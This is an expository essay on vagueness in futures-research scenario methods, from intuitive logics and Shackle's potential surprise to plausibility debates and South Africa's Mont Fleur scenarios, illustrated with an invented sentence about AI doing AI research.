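# Vagueness in scenario methods for futures research and its uses

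## What scenarios are and the ways they can be loose

In futures research, a scenario is an account of how the future might unfold. Governments, companies and scientific bodies write scenarios, usually several at a time, to test plans against different conditions or to start discussion about the future. A scenario need not claim to be likely. Scenario writers often leave out details a forecaster would have to supply, such as the year of an event, its size, the people responsible and its probability. Critics call this vagueness and consider it a fault, but many practitioners think the method depends on it.

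Here is a small example:

> In the early 2030s AI does much of the work of AI research and governments struggle to keep up.

Planners could usefully discuss that sentence for an hour, but in 2035 two honest people could review the same events and disagree about whether it had come true.

Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, trace the method to the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, in the 1950s. There, Herman Kahn wrote imagined sequences of events in enough detail to show causes and points of decision, and took the name "scenario" from the film business. In the 1970s Pierre Wack developed a version at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell that emphasised causes over probabilities, and Peter Schwartz's bestseller *The Art of the Long View* (1991) made it the default among consultants. Its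 popularity obscured the alternatives. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, counted 23 techniques, several of which calculate probabilities. Computer scientists took up scenarios late. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, found 59 papers from the decade to January 2025. Of these, 40 appeared between 2022 and 2024, and 21 dealt mainly with AI.

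### Definitions and types

Writers on scenarios have complained since the 1960s that nobody agrees on what the word means. To check this, Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, searched a library of books, reports and articles for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are". They got 405 hits, kept 77 usable definitions and grouped the most frequent words in them, which yielded six qualities. A scenario concerns the future, deals with outside conditions that its users do not control, is possible and plausible, and takes the form of a story or description. It is also prepared as part of a set and differs meaningfully from the other scenarios in that set.

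Most of the texts came from intuitive logics, the tradition associated with Shell, in which a group reasons from driving forces to a few contrasting stories. The synthesis therefore fits that tradition better than it fits the whole field, and a word count cannot show that two authors who both write "plausible" mean the same thing by it. Still, the 26 most frequent terms include no word for probability, a date or a deadline, so a scenario can meet this definition without containing any numbers.

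Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, cast the net wider and sort scenarios by the question that the user wants to answer. Predictive scenarios answer "what will happen?", explorative ones "what can happen?", and normative ones the question of how to reach a set target. Each type has two forms, which FoAM's *scenario methods*, the notes of an arts and research network, list as follows:

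- Predictive: forecasts, and what-if scenarios that start from a supposed event.
- Explorative: external scenarios, about forces beyond the user's control, and strategic ones, about the consequences of the user's own choices.
- Normative: preserving scenarios, which reach the target within present structures, and transforming ones, which change those structures.

Börjeson and colleagues include a predictive type of scenario because practitioners use the word that way, though they acknowledge that Kahn would have refused to call this type a scenario.

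The sentence about AI research could serve as any of the three. A forecaster who writes it means that this will happen. A planning group means that it can happen, and would set beside it another story in which governments cope well. A government that aims to keep up would treat it as the failure to avoid, and would work backwards from success to find the steps that lead there. A reader cannot tell from the wording which of these the author meant. Most of the disagreement over vagueness concerns explorative scenarios, but some of it comes from readers who mistake an explorative scenario for a forecast.

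### From one question to four stories

Intuitive logics has no formal axioms, and Wright and colleagues note in their review that published versions run from five steps to fifteen or more. Wright himself teaches one with eight stages. Most versions share the same core. Suppose a science ministry runs a workshop on AI, and the example sentence is one of the results.

The group begins by agreeing on a focal question and a time horizon, perhaps "How should we fund and oversee AI research up to 2035?" It leaves out anything that has no bearing on the question. It also does not have to date events within the period, because the horizon sets only the end. In the basic version of the method, the organisation that runs the exercise, here the ministry, is not an actor in the stories, because it wants to use them as test conditions for its own decisions.

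Participants then list driving forces, first alone and then together, usually going through politics, economics, society, technology, the environment and law in turn. Particular people and events disappear at this step. A participant may arrive worried about a named company or a bill stalled in a named parliament, but these become "pace of AI progress" and "speed of legislation". The headings become broader still when the group clusters related forces. Generalising in this way is practical because people can hold only a few ideas in mind at once. A force also outlasts any single event, since legislation may still be slow after the bill passes.

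The largest loss comes when the group picks its two critical uncertainties. It ranks the forces by how strongly they affect the focal question and how hard their outcome is to foresee, then keeps the two that score highest on both counts. The other forces can supply background, but they no longer distinguish one story from another. Bishop and colleagues note that five uncertainties with three possible states each would yield 3⁵ = 243 combinations, too many to write up or remember, while two uncertainties with two states each yield four. Morphological analysis, a related technique, starts with the larger set of combinations and removes those that contradict themselves, often with software, but its complexity makes it less common. FoAM's guide *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach* reports that the cut to two can cause tension among participants, although in some cases it gets at the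 core of the problem.

Say that the ministry settles on how much AI research AI comes to do, and on how well governments keep pace. Each of these is a continuum. The two-by-two grid keeps only the ends:

| | Governments keep up | Governments struggle to keep up |
|---|---|---|
| **AI does little of the work of AI research** | A familiar technology under steady supervision | Slow technology, and slower rules |
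| **AI does much of the work of AI research** | Rapid research under rules that change with it | The example sentence |

The group leaves out moderate outcomes because it wants contrast between the scenarios. The method is meant to explore the limits of what is possible, and four moderate futures would look much alike. It also assigns no probabilities, so the four scenarios are presented as equals, however likely the participants think each one is.

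Finally the group turns each cell into a story, often by dividing into four sub-groups. The writers add detail again by inventing events, arranging them by cause and effect, and asking whether each could plausibly lead to the next, where "plausible" means roughly what the people in the room can agree is reasonable. The story may include a scandal or a minister's resignation, but no step in the procedure calls for the share of research that AI does, the year in which that share passes some level, or the probability of any of it. Bishop and colleagues remark that most scenario methods offer very little guidance on writing the stories. Some of the looseness in a finished set is therefore deliberate, like the missing probabilities and the missing middle, but some is there only because nobody raised the matter, and an argument for deliberate looseness doesn't justify that.

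The ministry would then assess its options against each story. According to Wright and colleagues, this is often done with ticks and crosses, which is about as precise as stories of this sort allow.

### What a predictive model takes in and gives out

A predictive model is a formal procedure that turns stated inputs into numerical estimates. In the standard case that Bishop and colleagues describe, equations relate some variables to others, and the output is the expected value of a target variable at the time horizon, or a curve leading up to it. The simplest equation is Y = a + bX.

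In the model Y = a + bX, let Y be the percentage of AI research tasks that AI carries out in 2032, and let X be the number of times the computing power available for research doubles before then. An analyst estimates from past data that a = 10 and b = 8, and assumes five doublings (these figures are invented). The model gives Y = 10 + 8 × 5 = 50 per cent. If b is 5 instead, five doublings give 35 per cent. The analyst can vary the inputs, the coefficients or the list of variables, and Bishop and colleagues count each variation as a scenario too.

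The analyst had to put a number on everything in the equation, and the number it produced will be clearly right or wrong in 2032. The workshop needed only a shared sense of direction. But the equation cannot include struggling governments until somebody defines "struggling" as a variable. Its coefficient also comes from the past relation between X and Y, which may break down, and a group can write a story in which it does. Modellers therefore leave out details too, but they omit what they cannot measure, while the workshop omits whatever does not help to distinguish its four stories.

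Some techniques produce numbers but not probabilities. The 50 per cent above, for example, is a share of tasks, and the calculation does not estimate how likely that share is. Other techniques do give probabilities. In a probability tree, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along a branch. If there is a 40 per cent chance that AI comes to do half of the research, and a 50 per cent chance that governments then fall behind, the chance of both is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent. Cross-impact analysis extends the idea to many events at once. Experts estimate how probable each event is and how much every other event would change that probability, and a computer runs the whole table many times and counts the outcomes.

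### Five kinds of looseness

Someone who calls the example sentence vague may be making any of five complaints. Here "loose" covers all five, and "vague" keeps its stricter meaning. Each complaint needs a different repair, and each repair has a drawback. Each rewriting below starts from the original sentence, and the figures are again invented.

**Double meaning.** An expression is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct readings. Governments might struggle to write rules as fast as the technology changes, or they might struggle to build systems as good as those that companies own. "Keep up" covers both. An author can remove the ambiguity simply by choosing:

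> In the early 2030s, AI does much of the work of AI research, and governments struggle to write rules for AI as fast as the technology changes.

Any remaining disagreement among readers is now about the world rather than the wording, and the ministry knows that its problem is a matter for legislation. But the scenario no longer supports the other reading, so a defence official who had been thinking about state-owned systems won't find that concern in it. A group that cares about both concerns will need two scenarios or a longer one.

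**Borderline cases.** A term is vague, in the strict sense, if some cases neither clearly fit it nor clearly fail to. If AI does 90 per cent of the work, it does "much" of it, and at 2 per cent it does not. At 30 per cent a competent speaker may hesitate, and no further fact about the laboratories would settle the question. Here, unlike with ambiguity, asking the author may not help, since the author may have had no line in mind. Somebody has to draw one:

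> Between 1 January 2030 and 31 December 2033, AI does at least half of the work of AI research, measured by the hours people would have needed to do it, and governments struggle to keep up.

Anyone with the right data can now check the first half of the sentence. The second half is as loose as before, because no one can set a threshold for "struggle" without first deciding what governments are struggling to do. The new threshold is also partly arbitrary, since a world in which AI does 49 per cent of the work would count as a miss even though the ministry would face almost the same problems. People may also spend the afternoon arguing about why the measure uses hours and not the value of the results.

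**Omitted detail.** A description is general if it is true of many different outcomes because its author left details out. Generality and vagueness are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. The statement "AI does at least half of the work of AI research before 2040", with work measured in hours, is very general. It would be true whether the change came in 2031 or 2039, in one country or twenty, with good results or terrible ones. It doesn't describe how the change happens, but it has a sharp boundary, since every possible history either fits it or doesn't. "In March 2031 a laboratory in London releases powerful AI" specifies the month and the city but is still vague, because "powerful" has borderline cases that those details don't settle.

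To make the example less general, the author fills in who and how:

> In the early 2030s, AI does much of the AI research at two companies in California, mainly by writing code and running experiments, and the governments of the United States and Britain struggle to keep up.

A reader can picture this story and ask practical questions about it, such as which officials would hear of the change and from whom. But far fewer futures fit it. Several events together can never be more probable than any one of them (the conjunction rule), so each detail the author adds lowers the probability of the whole story or leaves it unchanged. A reader in Seoul may also conclude that the story does not apply to them.

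**Ranges.** A statement is imprecise if it gives a range or an order of magnitude in place of a single value. "Between 40 and 80 per cent" is imprecise and not at all vague, since both ends are exact. The sentence with the dates of 2030 and 2033 was imprecise in the same way: it had a clear test and still covered four years. With single values the example becomes:

> In 2032 AI does 60 per cent of the work of AI research and governments struggle to keep up.

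A budget office can use a scenario's figure of 60 per cent, and a modeller can put it into an equation or compare it with someone else's figure. Taken literally, it is almost certainly wrong, because an outcome of 58 per cent would refute it. Readers cannot tell whether the author had grounds for choosing 60 over 50 or just needed a number. A range would have shown them how much the author claims to know.

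**No probability.** The author can leave every word of the sentence alone and put a chance in front of it:

> There is a 20 per cent chance that in the early 2030s AI does much of the work of AI research and governments struggle to keep up.

The ministry can now weigh this future against others and decide how much to spend on preparing for it. An adviser who privately thought the chance was 60 per cent discovers a disagreement that was hidden when the story had no probability attached. But a busy minister may hear "20 per cent" and stop listening. The scenario has also moved, in the terms of Börjeson and colleagues, from what can happen towards what will happen.

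The probability is also hard to reconcile with the grid. Probabilities must add up to 100 per cent over all the possibilities, and the four cells leave some out, because the group discarded everything between the extremes. The ministry could give this story 20 per cent and each of the other three 10 per cent, and the remaining 50 per cent would belong to futures that nobody had described.

An author who wants to give a probability that others can check must first make some of the other repairs, by dealing with the ambiguity and the borderline cases. If two people cannot agree afterwards whether AI did "much" of the work, they cannot agree whether the 20 per cent was a good estimate. The author need not fill in the omitted detail, because "at least half of the work before 2040" can be given a probability even though it describes little of what that world would be like.

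## The case for plausible futures without probabilities

In the ministry's example, half of the probability went to futures that nobody had described. A group could describe more of them, for instance by putting the moderate outcomes back into the grid, but Shell's planners did not think that any group could describe them all. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde report in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability* that Shell avoided probabilities in its scenarios of the 1970s and 1980s because they assume a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes. A list with gaps leaves out some of the probability, as the ministry's grid did, and one with overlapping outcomes counts some futures twice. Over twenty years, people will invent and start things that nobody at the workshop has thought of, so no list can be complete.

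Shell also had practical reasons for leaving out probabilities. *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* (Derbyshire, 2017) describes how the company's forecasts and computer models had proved of limited value when a trend broke, the experience behind Pierre Wack's work there. Michael Jefferson, a former chief economist of Shell, adds that once a scenario had a probability attached, participants concentrated on the number and lost interest in examining low-probability futures, even those that could do the company great damage.

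One of Shell's scenarios described an oil crisis before the crises of the 1970s, and the company cut capacity while its rivals were left with too much. Writers still cite Wack's two 1985 case studies as evidence that the method works, but they are weak evidence for leaving out probabilities in particular. Only one company is involved, the accounts of its success come largely from people who worked there, and nobody can test whether Shell would have done worse if it had assigned probabilities to its scenarios.

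### Potential surprise

In the 1940s and 1950s, well before Shell used scenarios, the economist G. L. S. Shackle worked out a theory that fits Shell's later practice. He later wrote to Jefferson of an "essential unity" between the two. Shell's practice did not come from the theory, though. Jefferson found that none of the thirty or so scenario books on his shelves mentioned Shackle, and Derbyshire offers the theory as a justification after the fact.

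Shackle starts with probabilities that come from repeated trials. If someone tosses a coin a thousand times, the share of heads is a good guide to the next thousand tosses, because each toss is much like the last. He contrasts this with what he calls a crucial decision, which changes the circumstances so much that nobody will face the same choice again. Shell's cut in capacity was crucial in this sense, because the company could not try it many times and count the results, and could not easily reverse it.

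An economist of the 1950s could have replied that a probability can express a degree of belief and so needs no series of trials. Leonard Savage was then developing the theory of such subjective probabilities, which most economists adopted. Derbyshire argues that even if they are right, another problem remains, which he calls additivity.

Suppose the ministry decides, wrongly, that its four stories cover everything, and gives each 25 per cent. Then somebody suggests a fifth, in which a war cuts off the supply of chips and AI research nearly stops. If the group finds this story as believable as the others, all five get 20 per cent. If it gives the new story only 10 per cent, the other four might drop to 22.5 per cent each. Either way, the example sentence has become less probable because the group thought of another story, although nobody has learned anything new about AI research or governments.

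Shackle's alternative measures disbelief. People ask themselves how surprised they would be if an outcome happened, given how they see the world today. Zero means they see no obstacle to it, and the top of the scale means they would be astonished because it had seemed impossible. The scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. The ministry can score its four stories at zero, then add the war at zero without changing the others. If someone then proposes that every government will ban computers in 2031, the group might score that at nine out of ten, again without changing the others.

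A forecaster can avoid much of the trouble by keeping some probability back for "something else". If a group gives 20 per cent to each of the four stories and 20 per cent to this catch-all, it can later give the war 5 per cent by cutting the catch-all to 15, and the four stories stay at 20. Derbyshire maintains that the earlier probabilities would still need adjusting, but the arithmetic doesn't require it as long as the catch-all is large enough to cover the new story. Shackle makes the better point that anyone who uses a catch-all admits the list is incomplete. The group has then put a figure on what it has not imagined, and it is hard to see what it could base that figure on. The figure will probably be too low as well, since Derbyshire cites experiments in which people gave a combined category less probability than they gave its members separately. Additivity is therefore a good reason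 to distrust the numbers, but it doesn't show that nobody can state them coherently.

Potential surprise has the opposite weakness. If five futures all score zero, the ministry cannot use the scores to decide what to fund. Shackle did have a procedure for choosing between courses of action, which uses the size of the possible gains and losses as well as their potential surprise. A gain attracts more of the decision-maker's attention the larger it is and the less surprising it would be. If y(x) is the potential surprise of a gain of size x, she looks for the gain that maximises φ(x, y(x)), where φ rises with x and falls with y. She does the same for losses. She then compares the options by their "focus outcomes", the gain and the loss that most attract her attention in each, and chooses the option whose pair she prefers.

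If the ministry were considering building its own laboratory, the focus gain might be a cure for a common disease, which would be somewhat surprising but enormously valuable. The focus loss might be a building full of obsolete equipment, which would not be surprising. The calculation leaves out every outcome in between. Derbyshire thinks the corners of the two-by-two grid reflect the same interest in plausible extremes.

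The procedure is more subjective than its symbols suggest. Two officials with different appetites for risk can choose different options, and the theory gives neither of them grounds to correct the other. Rating surprise is also open-ended, because the rater asks what might prevent an outcome, then what might prevent that obstacle, and so on until the rater decides to stop.

### No more precise than the knowledge behind it

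Long before Shell had scenarios, John Maynard Keynes had doubted that anyone could calculate a probability for matters such as a European war or the price of copper in twenty years. "We simply do not know," he wrote in 1937. Derbyshire and colleagues quote him, and borrow an example from Gärdenfors and Sahlin to show what a number can conceal. A certain Miss Julie is invited to bet on three tennis matches:

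- In match A she knows both players well, has watched them several times, and expects a very close contest.
- In match B she has never heard of either player.
- In match C she knows only that one player is a professional and the other an amateur, and she can't tell which is which.

She has no reason to favour either player in any of the three matches, so she might give each a 50 per cent chance. Yet many people would bet on match A and refuse the others. Keynes called the amount of evidence behind a judgement its "evidential weight", which is high for match A and close to zero for match B. Derbyshire and colleagues propose that workshops rank their driving forces by weight and build the grid from the broad, critical forces they have the least evidence about.

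The example shows that "50 per cent" is an incomplete report. Miss Julie could complete it by adding that she knows nothing about the players. Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai (2005), in *Representing and communicating deep uncertainty in climate-change assessments*, consider this a poor remedy. A reader can't do much with a likelihood when its author reports very low confidence in it, and some combinations of likelihood and confidence are contradictory. For example, nobody can be 99 per cent sure of rain tomorrow and also have little idea whether it will rain.

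They would instead have the expert change the kind of statement. Their scale has six levels. The expert starts at the top and moves down whenever he cannot defend a statement at the current level. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Level | What the assessor has to defend | What the ministry's adviser might say |
|---|---|---|
| Full probability distribution | The 5th and 95th percentiles, and the shape of the curve against other shapes | A probability for every possible share of AI research that AI does in 2032 |
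| Bounds | A range with about a 10 per cent chance of missing the outcome | The share will be between 15 and 80 per cent |
| First-order estimate | A rough size that stays the same under different assumptions | The share will be some tens of per cent |
| Expected sign or trend | A direction, with much better arguments for it than against it | The share will be higher than it is today |
| Ambiguous sign or trend | Plausible arguments in both directions | The number of human researchers may rise because each achieves more, or fall because AI replaces them |
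| Effective ignorance | The admission that every available argument is very weak | Nobody can say how all this would affect trust in government |

The scale follows the rule that a statement should be no more precise than the knowledge behind it. Kandlikar and colleagues wrote for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. They tried the scale on a chart from the IPCC's third assessment report that showed how strongly various substances warm or cool the planet. They thought a full probability distribution was reasonable for greenhouse gases. A distribution for sulphate particles would have implied more knowledge than scientists had, but there were good arguments that the particles cool the planet, so the sign of the effect could be given. The published range for mineral dust ran from cooling to warming, which suggests an ambiguous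 sign, but the chart showed it as a line with two definite ends that readers could easily mistake for real bounds.

Kandlikar and colleagues concede that a policymaker who wants to compare risks will find such a mixture of statements awkward. They expect critics to object that they use probabilities where the science allows them and words elsewhere. They answer that "we just do not know" may be more useful for policy than illusory precision. Their scale also has a vague boundary, because they set no threshold between an expected and an ambiguous sign. A numerical threshold would require precision that the assessor lacks at that level, so they ask for written reasons instead.

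False precision can change what people do. Parker and Risbey, in *False Precision, Surprise and Improved Uncertainty Assessment*, imagine a decision-maker who will adopt a policy only if the probability of some event exceeds 65 per cent. An expert believes the probability is between 60 and 80 per cent but reports 70. The decision-maker adopts the policy, which she might not have done if she had seen the range.

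Parker and Risbey draw on the principle of faithfulness, under which a report should imply neither less nor more uncertainty than its author believes there is. Scenario writers may find this principle less comfortable. If the adviser who privately put the example sentence at 60 per cent tells the minister only that the story is plausible, he has misreported what he thinks. The argument from ignorance justifies leaving out a probability only when the author has none to give. It also doesn't excuse other kinds of looseness. "Keep up" had two meanings because of the sentence's wording, and better knowledge of the future would not have removed either of them.

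Parker and Risbey also have something to say about futures that nobody has listed. Nobody can specify an unknown unknown, but people can recognise conditions that make surprises more common. They name five:

- The system is complex.
- People know little about it.
- They think that they know more than they do.
- It has surprised them before.
- It is now under conditions unlike those in which they studied it.

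A group that finds several of these present can reasonably conclude that the risk of surprise is substantial, and should usually make its other statements less precise as a result. This gives some basis for the forecaster's catch-all, but rarely if ever enough to justify a precise probability, such as 20 per cent rather than 30.

### Is "plausible" a probability in disguise?

It is unclear what a group gains by replacing "probable" with "plausible", since "plausible" is also vague and may bring back the judgement the group meant to avoid. Van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, notes that people who work on futures often use the three terms interchangeably. Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues (2017), in *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, decline to assign probabilities to scenarios but define a plausible scenario as one that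 is "neither too improbable nor too familiar". Applying that test requires some view of how probable the scenario is.

Derbyshire himself has helped produce evidence for the objection. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that simulated the step of intuitive logics in which participants choose two extreme outcomes for a cluster of driving forces. One group of participants considered the coronavirus in Britain and another the British housing market. The instructions asked for extreme values that were "probable", "plausible" or "surprising". The values for "probable" and "plausible" did not differ significantly, and a follow-up found that participants understood the two words in similar ways. Participants gave more extreme values when asked for "surprising" ones than when asked for either of the others.

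A non-significant difference doesn't prove that two words mean the same thing, and a more extreme value isn't necessarily a better one. Participants also chose numbers on their own, while people in a real workshop argue about stories. Still, the result undermines the claim that a group will think more widely simply because it stops talking about probability. Derbyshire and colleagues suspect that people judge plausibility by what they already know and have seen happen, much as they judge probability. The finding is more favorable to Shackle's approach, which asks how surprising an outcome would be.

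Researchers have tried to define "plausible" more precisely. In 2009 Cynthia Selin and Arnim Wiek led a meeting on plausibility at Arizona State University, described on the research consortium CSPO's page *Plausibility Project Workshop*. Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, then proposed that a scenario is plausible enough when there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable". They set out indications to look for and illustrated them with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. In the ministry's case, an indication might be that AI already does much of the work in one laboratory, or that regulators once fell years behind some other technology. A sceptic can check claims like these without anyone first assigning a probability.

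This improves on a show of hands, but "enough" evidence has borderline cases too. Much of the evidence will also come from what has already happened somewhere, so the test may favour futures that resemble the past. Shell gave up probabilities partly to make room for futures that don't resemble it.

Selin returned to the subject in 2014 with Rafael Ramírez, analysing how people have used the terms "plausibility" and "probability". As Derbyshire reports, they found that some writers treat the possible as part of the probable while others do the reverse. They traced the quarrel to cultural differences between people who prefer numbers and people who prefer words, between those who hope to approximate prediction and those who think it impossible, and between those who see scenario work as a science and those who see it as an art. They also wanted scholars to stop treating plausibility and probability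 as an either/or choice. Their analysis explains why the quarrel has lasted so long, and it means that defenders of plausibility need not claim that it involves no judgement of likelihood, but it doesn't give the ministry a way to decide which stories are plausible.

The best reply to the objection is probably to accept part of it. Calling a story plausible means, among other things, judging that its chance is too high to ignore, without claiming to know how high. Parker and Risbey include a statement of this kind in their own list of ways to report uncertainty: a range of plausible values, with a note that nobody can assign probabilities to them. They place it below ranges with a rough probability and above order-of-magnitude estimates. A group that knows no more than this can say "plausible" and still follow the rule about precision.

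This leaves open who decides how high is too high to ignore. Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios?!*, observes that scholars widely assume plausibility makes scenarios effective, though they know little about how users judge it. A writer and a reader may therefore draw the line in different places without noticing. The field still uses the word, and Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, present scenarios as plausible futures, not predictions. In the journal issue they introduce, one study includes plausibility among its criteria for judging the climate scenarios of 24 large Australian companies.

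The engine maker Rolls-Royce used scenarios without probabilities to test investment proposals, according to Ramírez and colleagues, some of whom helped to run the exercise. From 2016 every proposal had to take account of three scenarios for 2040 and say what, if anything, the company should do about each. Management rejected proposals that did not. This is a sensible way to catch plans that work in only one future, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on protection against one scenario when the same money could prepare the company for another. Any split of the money, even an equal one, implies weights that the group declined to state.

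For that reason, some scholars want the weights stated explicitly. Stephen Millett would keep plausible scenarios and attach subjective probabilities to them. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, complains that people often invoke "deep uncertainty" to rule out numbers altogether. They trace the idea to the economist Frank Knight, but Cooke reads Knight as meaning subjective probability and expecting science to learn to measure it.

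## The case for loose scenarios as a basis for discussion

Another argument for loose scenarios is that they help people who disagree start a discussion. Unlike the arguments for leaving out probabilities, it doesn't depend on how little anyone knows about the future. Suppose the ministry's next workshop includes a trade unionist, an executive from an AI company and a defence official. They disagree about most things, including what it would mean for governments to "keep up". If the ministry insisted on a definition first, they might spend the whole day on it. With the loose sentence, they can start talking at once and discover along the way that they had different things in mind.

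### Three accounts of useful looseness

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), by the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of biology James Griesemer, explains how people can cooperate without first agreeing. Star and Griesemer studied the early decades of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence for his theories about evolution and the environment. Amateur collectors wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife, and trappers wanted to be paid. All of them handled the same specimens, maps and field notes.

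Star and Griesemer call such things boundary objects. Different groups can share a boundary object because it is loosely defined in common use, and each group then defines it more tightly for its own work. It must also stay recognisable as it passes between them. Grinnell ensured this by giving collectors strict instructions on what to record about each animal. On this account, the example sentence could work as a boundary object because it fixes a period and a subject. The unionist could develop it into a story about jobs and the defence official into one about state-owned systems, and they could still compare notes, which they could not do if they had started from "AI will change everything".

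The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg made a more political argument in *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984). He held that people who speak for organisations often have good reasons to be unclear, and called the practice strategic ambiguity. His "ambiguity" covers most of what is called looseness here. If a university commits to "excellence", every department can support the goal while pursuing its own projects. Its leaders can later change direction without abandoning the goal, and can deny having promised anything specific. A loose text should therefore hold a coalition together as long as nobody has to choose between interpretations.

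Neither work is about scenarios. Kees van der Heijden, who had worked on scenarios at Shell, subtitled his 1996 book *The Art of Strategic Conversation*. *Scenarios of change in South Africa* (Galer 2004) uses his term for a process that can help people with very different views develop a common language, whatever the quality of the analysis behind the stories. On this view, gaps in the scenarios are useful because participants have to explain to each other how they would fill them. A strategic conversation therefore works only if someone asks what the words mean, unlike Eisenberg's coalition, which benefits when nobody asks.

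Burt, Mackay and Mendibil (2021), in *Overcoming multi-stakeholder fragmented narratives in land use, woodland and forestry policy*, studied a one-day workshop on Scottish forestry in which seventeen people from thirteen organisations, including public agencies, sawmills and the farmers' union, built four scenarios. The Scottish government had a precise target of 10,000 hectares of new woodland a year, and planting had fallen short. The participants all knew the target, but they had unintentionally read the policy behind it in different ways, and some thought it favoured public benefits over timber.

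One group wrote a story called "Where have all the trees gone?", in which disconnected policies lead to less planting and more imports. As they discussed it, participants began to see their own part in the problem, and a speaker suggested that farming and forestry could work as partners. Burt and colleagues had three observers and a video recording, so the evidence that people noticed their differences is fairly good. However, they had no ordinary meeting for comparison, and a change of attitude in one day doesn't show that the discussion led to more planting.

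### Mont Fleur

The best-known exercise of this kind took place in South Africa. In February 1990 the government released Nelson Mandela and legalised the African National Congress (ANC) and other banned organisations. The first elections open to all races followed in April 1994. In between, South Africans set up dozens of forums where opponents could discuss subjects such as housing and education. *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (Global Business Network, 2019) reprints the 1992 report of a forum that used scenarios. Adam Kahane, who worked for Shell when he facilitated the forum, wrote the introduction.

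The exercise began in mid-1991, when the economist Pieter le Roux received a request to organise another conference on the economy and decided to try something else. With the political scientist Vincent Maphai he assembled a team of 22, though the printed list has 25 names, including Kahane and the administrator. The team included Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni from the ANC's economic planning department, an economist from the rival Pan Africanist Congress, trade unionists, academics, and executives from mining and other businesses. They took part as individuals, so nothing they said committed their organisations. The report describes the group as left of centre.

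The team held three three-day workshops at the Mont Fleur conference centre near Cape Town between September 1991 and March 1992. It started with 30 stories, including ones about a revolution, a right-wing revolt and a free-market utopia. An ANC member proposed one called "Growth through Repression", a play on the ANC slogan "Growth through Redistribution". Kahane doubts that a normal party debate on the left would have allowed it. Participants were supposed to challenge a story on its plausibility and consistency, whatever they thought of its politics. On these grounds, they rejected a story in which the Chinese Red Army helps to liberate South Africa. The team first narrowed the list to nine stories, then to four by the end of the second workshop.

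The team arranged the four by asking three questions in order. Will negotiations produce a settlement? If so, will the transition be rapid and decisive? If so, will the new government's policies be sustainable? Three yes-or-no questions could give 2³ = 8 combinations, but here each "no" ends the line of questions, which leaves four:

- **Ostrich** (no settlement). The white government hardens its position, talks collapse, and it forms a "moderate alliance" that the liberation movements reject. Resistance and repression drive away capital and skills. The parties probably return to the table in the end, in worse conditions than before.
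- **Lame Duck** (a settlement, but a slow transition). A coalition governs for most of the decade under minority vetoes and "sunset clauses", which phase out the old system gradually. Even if the coalition governs well, investors hold back because they don't know who will come next.
- **Icarus** (a rapid transition, but unsustainable policies). A popular government spends heavily to make up for the past. Living standards rise for a year or two, until inflation and a shortage of foreign currency bring the economy down. The poor end up worse off than they began.
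- **Flight of the Flamingos** (yes to all three). Growth starts slowly, as flamingos do when they take off, and business confidence returns over several years.

The Mont Fleur stories contain some numbers, although Galer's comparison of South African scenario projects lists their economic growth as unquantified. In Flamingos, growth averages close to five per cent a year and the incomes of the poor rise by six to nine per cent. In Icarus, the budget deficit goes well above ten per cent. The team also made some judgements of likelihood. It considered civil collapse and a successful insurrection as possible endings for Ostrich, but gave them less weight than a return to negotiations.

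The team mainly left open the points on which its members still disagreed. They "agreed to differ" on where the Flamingos scenario would finally lead. Some expected it to prepare the way for a more radical left-wing programme, and others for a freer market. They agreed that citizens must take part in government, but some wanted Swiss-style referendums and others wanted three-party forums. They listed conditions for success but declined to write a plan for meeting them.

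The report is also openly vague in the strict sense. A box headed "Borderline Questions" explains that the boundaries between Flamingos and two of the other stories may be blurred. Some compromises were necessary for any settlement, but too many would produce Lame Duck. Some social spending was necessary for the Flamingos to take off, but too much would produce Icarus, and the team did not know how much was too much. This seems a good use of a borderline case, because the team showed readers where more analysis or bargaining was needed instead of inventing a threshold.

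### What Mont Fleur changed

The team published the stories as a newspaper insert, made a half-hour video with cartoons, and presented them to more than fifty groups, including the leadership of the ANC and the governing National Party. Kahane reports that the names caught on. A preacher urged a congregation towards the Flamingos, a caller to a rural radio station worried about Lame Duck, and President F. W. de Klerk reportedly said, "I am not an Ostrich." At least one party, which Kahane doesn't name, reconsidered its approach to the constitutional negotiations.

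The largest claim concerns economic policy. Many people expected an ANC government to spend freely, and its caution surprised them. Manuel later became finance minister and Mboweni governor of the central bank, so two people who had helped to write the warning about Icarus were in a position to act on it. A column in the Daily Maverick credits the Flamingos story with foreseeing the fiscal prudence of those years. That prudence is weak evidence of foresight, because one of four contrasting stories will often look right afterwards, and some of the people who wrote this one helped to bring it about. It is better evidence of influence, but nobody can say what Manuel and Mboweni would have done without the three weekends at Mont Fleur, and they were also hearing from business leaders and foreign lenders.

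Kahane claims only that the project, together with other forums and "many other factors", helped to build a common vocabulary. Galer reports that a study for the United Nations Development Programme found grounds to call the project "a spectacular success". But the study relied mainly on interviews with participants, who had reason to think well of their own work. It also raised the possibility that South Africans were unusually ready for this kind of dialogue. Galer leaves open what effect the scenarios had.

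The workshop's longer-term effects are hard to test. Cairns and Wright, in *Making scenario interventions matter*, question whether the population at large benefited, and point to South Africa's later decline in an index of perceived corruption and its 105th place among 156 countries in a ranking of happiness. Workshops could not have prevented most of the problems behind those rankings, so the rankings are very weak evidence about whether this one helped.

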